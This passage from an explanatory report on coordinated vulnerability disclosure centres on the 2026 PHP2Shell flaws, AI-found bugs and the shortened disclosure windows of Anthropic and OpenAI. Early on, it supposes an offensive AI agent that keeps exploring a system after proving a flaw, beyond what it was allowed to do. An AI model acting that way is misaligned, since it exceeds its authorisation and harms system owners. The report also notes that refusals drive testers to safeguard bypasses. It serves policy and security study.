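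Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only what is necessary to prove that a flaw exists and not to take or delete data. It recognises their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. A person testing one prompt can easily comply, but an offensive agent might not if it keeps exploring after proving the flaw, so its operators would need to stop it at that point.

None of the ten state AI bills reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for them. The review is by Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for safer conditions for security researchers. All ten bills regulate large AI developers. They come from seven states, and four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

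Disclose.io expects the bills to affect security researchers indirectly, though it presents this as its own inference. Many of the bills require developers to plan against catastrophic cyberattacks, typically defined as those causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No authorised security test comes near these thresholds, but a developer cannot tell from a single request where it will lead, so it may refuse anything that resembles hacking. A bill in Michigan covers attacks "assisted by" a model, whether or not the system's owner had agreed. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so it excludes tests done with the owner's permission. Disclose.io notes that companies were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted the bills. Stricter refusals would also push honest testers towards bypasses, which break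 the developer's terms.

Researchers in Britain have less protection. In May, Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported UK researchers' warning that Britain was the only major Western economy without a legal defence for security professionals. According to a September issue, an amendment before the House of Lords would only require the government to report within a year on whether to create such a defence.

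A safe harbour also covers only what the company offering it has the power to permit. The developer of the furniture team's model can promise not to sue over the added paragraph, but it cannot authorise an attack on the retailer's website.

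## Flaws found by AI agents and the shorter disclosure window

Unlike most safeguard bypasses, the flaw in the program behind the furniture retailer's website can be permanently fixed. Coordinated disclosure developed for flaws of this kind, when finding them took enough skill that they could stay secret for months. AI agents have made such flaws much easier to find. In October 2026, a secret effort to repair two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, broke down two days before the planned release. A month later, Anthropic announced that it would cut its disclosure window for serious flaws from 90 days to 30.

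### Several finders of one PHP flaw

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, reports in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that both flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In the first, if a request reaches its memory limit at a particular moment, PHP may leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request may use that memory.

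PHP's developers had known about part of this since 2024, when one of them noticed the memory problem while fixing a finding from the security company Quarkslab's audit of the language that year. Nobody found a practical attack. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team needed consensus to decide and could not reach it, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation now calls the delay a structural failure.

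Proof of a working attack ended the delay. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in open-source software and helps fix them. On 11 August Calif reported a way to run code remotely through the 2024 memory problem, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a post of 21 October, credits the remote attack's discovery to Calif's use of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, a cloud security company, found both flaws independently and reported further methods of attack on 24 August.

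Calif was working in OpenAI's programme with OpenAI's model, so the coincidence of the two reports is not very surprising. Wiz's discovery is better evidence that separate teams now find the same flaw within weeks of each other. There is also some evidence against this, since the foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year and does not credit that scan with finding the flaw.

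### The leak and the emergency release

The repair took ten weeks. During that time the developers gave the patch to Linux distributors and others who would have to pass it on, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies wanted the patch and the announcement released together because current models can quickly turn news of a flaw into an attack.

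The two flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. The foundation had planned to release the fix on Thursday but moved it to Wednesday. In an advance notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), PHP asked users to prepare and reserved the right to release the fix even sooner. The notice listed the severity of both flaws as 9.2 out of 10 but did not describe them.

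Drawing on the foundation's account, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that two companies with advance knowledge then made matters worse. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working on several targets, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on Wednesday, the software distributor Chainguard published versions of PHP that already contained the fix. An attacker could compare these with the old versions to find the flaw while everyone else was still waiting for the patch. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment.

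PHP released the fix at about 14:00 UTC. Daniel Scherzer, a developer who had joined the foundation in September, published the changes after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). By then companies and governments were taking hundreds of websites offline as a precaution.

The known disclosures all came from people, and a shorter window would have helped only by giving them less time to leak the flaw by mistake. But someone may have known about the flaw before the leak. Amazon's security team, which runs decoy servers (honeypots) that record attacks, later found an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers circulated. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes the team as unsure how the attacker had learned of the flaw. The honeypot record would look the same whether the attacker had learned of it from an earlier leak or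 discovered it independently.

### What attackers achieved

Attempts were common, but few were confirmed to have succeeded. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports a first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch and nine source addresses over the first 48 hours. OffSeq's decoys only imitate a server, so they could not show whether an attack would have worked. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. By 22 October, attempts had reached the millions, according to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*.

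The first confirmed break-in Tsai records was into a honeypot run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Wiz reported seeing only a limited number of attempts and no public exploit that worked against arbitrary targets, though some partners had shown it private ones. One explanation, which Tsai quotes from a summary of a video by the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that an attack has to reach the same "slot" on the server more than once. This is easy on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

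On 25 October the security company Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign, assisted by AI, that had taken full control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with a second flaw. Some of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, instead reports that the attackers compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries.

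Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The small number of known victims does not settle the question, because it may be small only because so many administrators patched or switched off their servers on 20 October. The only information available then was a severity score and a rumour, and given that, going offline for a few hours was reasonable for most sites.

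Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's research group Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch, because the project no longer supports versions older than 8.2. Those systems would have been exposed once the flaws became public, whether the disclosure window was 30 days or much longer.

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes a further flaw that became public two days after the October release and was still unpatched on 19 November. For almost four weeks, anyone could read about that flaw but no official fix existed, as happens whenever a deadline passes without a patch. The risk was lower this time because the critical flaws in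 the November release affected only unusual setups, according to *Alert* (Paločková, 2026).

### Anthropic's new timetable

Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, so it needs a policy for reporting them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, shortens most of the policy's deadlines for reports made on or after 1 January 2027.

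Suppose that Anthropic had found the flaw in the retailer's shop program and reported it to the program's maker on Monday 4 January 2027. The old and new policies would give these dates:

| What happens | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| The maker never replies, so Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 3 February (30 days) | 19 January (15 days) |
| No patch appears, and the flaw is of high or critical severity | Disclosure on 4 April (90 days) | Disclosure on 3 February (30 days) |
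| No patch appears, and the flaw is less severe | Disclosure on 4 April (90 days) | Disclosure on 18 February (45 days) |
| The maker releases a patch on 25 January | Full technical details on 11 March (45 days later) | Full technical details on 24 February (30 days later) |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Disclosure on 11 January (7 days) | Disclosure on 11 January (7 days) |

If a maker patches on 25 January, the full details stay private until three weeks after the deadline for an unpatched serious flaw, which is a sensible reward for acting. The coordinator is worse off because it now has 15 days to find somebody who can repair a program with a serious flaw, down from 60 under the old policy.

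Reports already in progress on 1 January keep their existing deadlines. A serious flaw that Anthropic reports on 31 December therefore stays private until 31 March if nobody fixes it, while one that it reports a day later becomes public on 31 January.

Anthropic makes exceptions for flaws that nobody can repair quickly. These include flaws in software hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. In those cases, the company will agree on a timetable with the vendor. The new deadlines also do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those Anthropic's free scanning service sends directly to open-source projects.

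Anthropic has not published some serious flaws that it reported to maintainers more than 90 days ago, even though the deadline in its current policy has passed. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days before it lists the flaws on a public dashboard under its updated policy. An unenforced deadline puts little pressure on anyone, so the effect of the 30-day rule will depend on whether Anthropic keeps to it.

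A 30-day limit, counted from Calif's report of the PHP flaw, would have expired on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported more ways to attack the same weakness and nearly six weeks before a fix was ready. The old 90-day limit would have left time to spare. Anthropic could perhaps have interpreted its exception for shared standards broadly enough to cover a repair that threatened so many extensions, but its policy does not clearly allow this.

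### When a shorter window protects users

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers do not know about it. Anthropic argues that the 90-day window made sense when a second discovery was unlikely and flaws were repaired at human speed, and that neither is true any longer. When one model can find a flaw, other models will increasingly find it too, and models can also help write the patch.

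This is a good argument for fixing flaws faster. It supports publishing an unfixed flaw only if the threat of publication makes vendors fix flaws faster, because publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on the rate of rediscovery.

Let *p* be the chance that some attacker finds the flaw in any 30 days. If that chance stays constant, the probability that the flaw is still secret after *t* days is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *t*/30. Suppose also that a vendor with a long window takes 70 days to fix the flaw, about as long as PHP did. The middle columns give the average number of days on which attackers know about the flaw and users have no fix:

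| Chance of discovery by an attacker in 30 days | Secret until a fix on day 70 | Deadline met, with a fix on day 30 | Deadline missed, with publication on day 30 and a fix on day 70 | Share of vendors that must meet the deadline for users to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 40.3 | 97% |
| 20% | 15.4 | 3.1 | 43.1 | 69% |
| 50% | 35.3 | 8.4 | 48.4 | 33% |

When rediscovery is rare, a 30-day deadline helps only if almost every vendor meets it, but a third of vendors is enough when an attacker has an even chance of finding the flaw each month. The calculation overstates the benefit of short deadlines in one respect, because a flaw that one attacker knows is less dangerous than one that thousands can read about. It understates the benefit in another, because users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature.

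Nobody seems to have measured *p*. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. The closest figure comes from dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex flagged patterns matching four of six dnsmasq flaws that later received CVE numbers. That is a high proportion, but it comes from one program and a company describing its own product. Cases such as PHP are also a biased sample, because a flaw is more likely to make the news when two teams find it. Maintainers could supply much better evidence by publishing how many of their valid reports describe a flaw that somebody else had already reported.

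The speed of attacks after disclosure is better documented, though again mostly through single cases. Rapid7 found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day, but this figure leaves out flaws that never became widely exploited. In July 2026, researchers disclosed a chain of flaws in WordPress, the most common program for running websites. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that scanning began immediately and attack tools appeared within hours. An administrator who installs updates once a week would have installed the fix too late, however long the private window had been.

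Researchers who build an offensive agent can estimate how likely others are to rediscover the flaws it finds. If the furniture team's agent finds the flaw in the shop program, the team can rerun it from the beginning ten times, using two or three publicly available models. If eight of the ten runs find the flaw, the team should assume that an attacker who examines the program will find it too, and press for a quick repair. One success in ten would justify a longer window. The team should report the result in the paper to give reviewers a reason for the chosen window.

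### Whether private reports still have special value

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go, thinks AI has removed the basis for coordinated disclosure. Maintainers may ignore an ordinary suggestion, but custom obliges them to answer a security report quickly and credit the finder. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) explains the custom as a trade in which maintainers owed the finder something for offering a rare insight and keeping it confidential.

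He argues that both halves of the trade have lost their value, because maintainers can get the same insight by running a model themselves, and attackers can run one without waiting for anyone to publish. Maintainers are now short of time to decide which findings are real, and a stranger's report does not save them any. He concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models yet, but expects open models to catch up within one to three months.

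The PHP case supports only part of this. The developers already knew about the problem in 2024, but that did them little good because they could not tell how dangerous it was. A demonstration by outsiders made it their top priority. Confidentiality also seems to have helped, since the earliest known attempt came 67 days after Calif's report, and the exploits circulated on the evening of the leak did not appear to work. A report with a working demonstration was still special in August 2026, although a list of suspicious lines of code probably was not.

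Valsorda's argument raises the standard for a useful report from a research team. The team should reproduce each flaw by hand, attach a test that fails on the current code, and offer a patch if it can. It should not expect a prompt reply or credit for forwarding its agent's output. If he is right about confidentiality, the team also has less reason to delay its paper for months, though it would still need to give users a fix before publishing an attack method.

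Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux to businesses, defends the older practice. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, maintains that the speed at which AI finds flaws and writes exploits cannot replace a human process that depends on trust. Distributors have practical reasons to agree, because they need early access to a patch to prepare their own versions. In the October case, that trust held for two months among many organisations but failed at two of them. Those failures are a reason to choose participants more carefully, but not to abandon early access, because without it every distributor would have started work on the same day as the attackers.

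On this view, a named person on the research team should read every report before it goes out, answer questions about it, and agree on a publication date with the maintainers. An agent that emails its own findings would fail this standard even if all of them were correct. Others who work on disclosure are less sure what to do. In a June conference talk, *Coordinated disclosure is dead. Is it?*, Segitz (2026) described the challenge from AI and asked the audience for a solution instead of offering one.

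### Maintainers' workload

Many of the people who receive these reports are volunteers or belong to very small teams. Since 1 July, PHP's security team had published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to help group reports with the same cause, but a person still makes each decision and works on each patch. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that a vast number of other programs use, suspended their reporting channels for a month in the summer. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but then found he had no good argument against it.

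Careful finders can overwhelm a project too. In the first week of OpenAI's programme, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits worked with 19 projects, found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) compares the output of current models to a firehose and says maintainers have to separate real flaws from plausible mistakes. OpenAI says security engineers review the programme's findings before a maintainer sees them and help projects develop and test patches.

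Short deadlines add to the strain on maintainers. A maintainer who receives ten serious reports on the same day has nine days for each under a 90-day window, but three under a 30-day window. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and promises to include a patch or workaround where possible, and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project a large batch of reports. The second promise is more useful because a maintainer still has to check a patch that somebody else wrote.

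A university team should follow the same rule. Suppose that its agent searches 200 open-source projects and flags 900 possible flaws. If the team sent all 900, it could report a large number in its abstract, but volunteers would have to do the verification. The team should instead confirm the findings itself, send the most dangerous first, and ask each project how many it can handle. The paper should then state how many findings maintainers accepted, how many they rejected and how many are still awaiting a decision. Most audits would count "We reported 900 vulnerabilities" as full disclosure, although the reports may have burdened maintainers more than they helped them.

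### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI has had a policy for flaws that it finds in other people's software since June 2025. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers open-source and commercial programs and explicitly includes flaws that AI agents find. After the PHP release it proposed a further procedure for critical flaws in very widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

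1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also point advanced models at the fix to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need a head start receive early access. A hosting company might test a workaround, and a security company might write rules that block the attack.
3. Governments join in. For PHP these included the White House and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.
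4. Once the fix and the schedule are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, everyone publishes guidance and helps users to install the patch.

Maintainers decide which organisations hear about a flaw early, based on what each one protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. They give each one only as much detail as its job requires. The participants revisit the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start to use it, or the fix stalls.

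The second and fourth stages are the difficult ones, because every new participant could cause a leak. If 50 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. Telling fewer organisations would lower that figure but leave more users unprotected on the day of the release. OpenAI has not resolved this and is asking maintainers and researchers how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak, and how long disclosure windows should be.

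Most papers on offensive agents will never involve a flaw on this scale. If one does, the authors should tell the maintainers and let them decide who else to tell, even if the authors have friends at a large hosting company. The authors can also help in the first stage by running their agent against the proposed patch, since a patch can be incomplete, as PHP's was. Few people are better placed to do this than the team whose agent found the flaw.

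Peer review creates a risk that the plan does not mention. If a paper is submitted before the patch is released, several reviewers and perhaps an ethics committee will see it, and the maintainers chose none of them. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, and in October two CVE numbers were enough to start a search. The submitted version should therefore leave out the affected program's name and anything that could identify it. The authors can give the chairs the date of their report and add the details once users have had time to install the fix.

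OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should use a flaw to repair systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log into. It imagines continuous scanning of the whole internet that would either warn a site's owner or patch the site. This might reach some of the old PHP servers that will otherwise stay vulnerable. But repairing a stranger's server through a flaw still means breaking into it, and a patch that works on most websites will break others. A research team that wanted to test such an agent would first need each owner's permission, as it would to test an attack.
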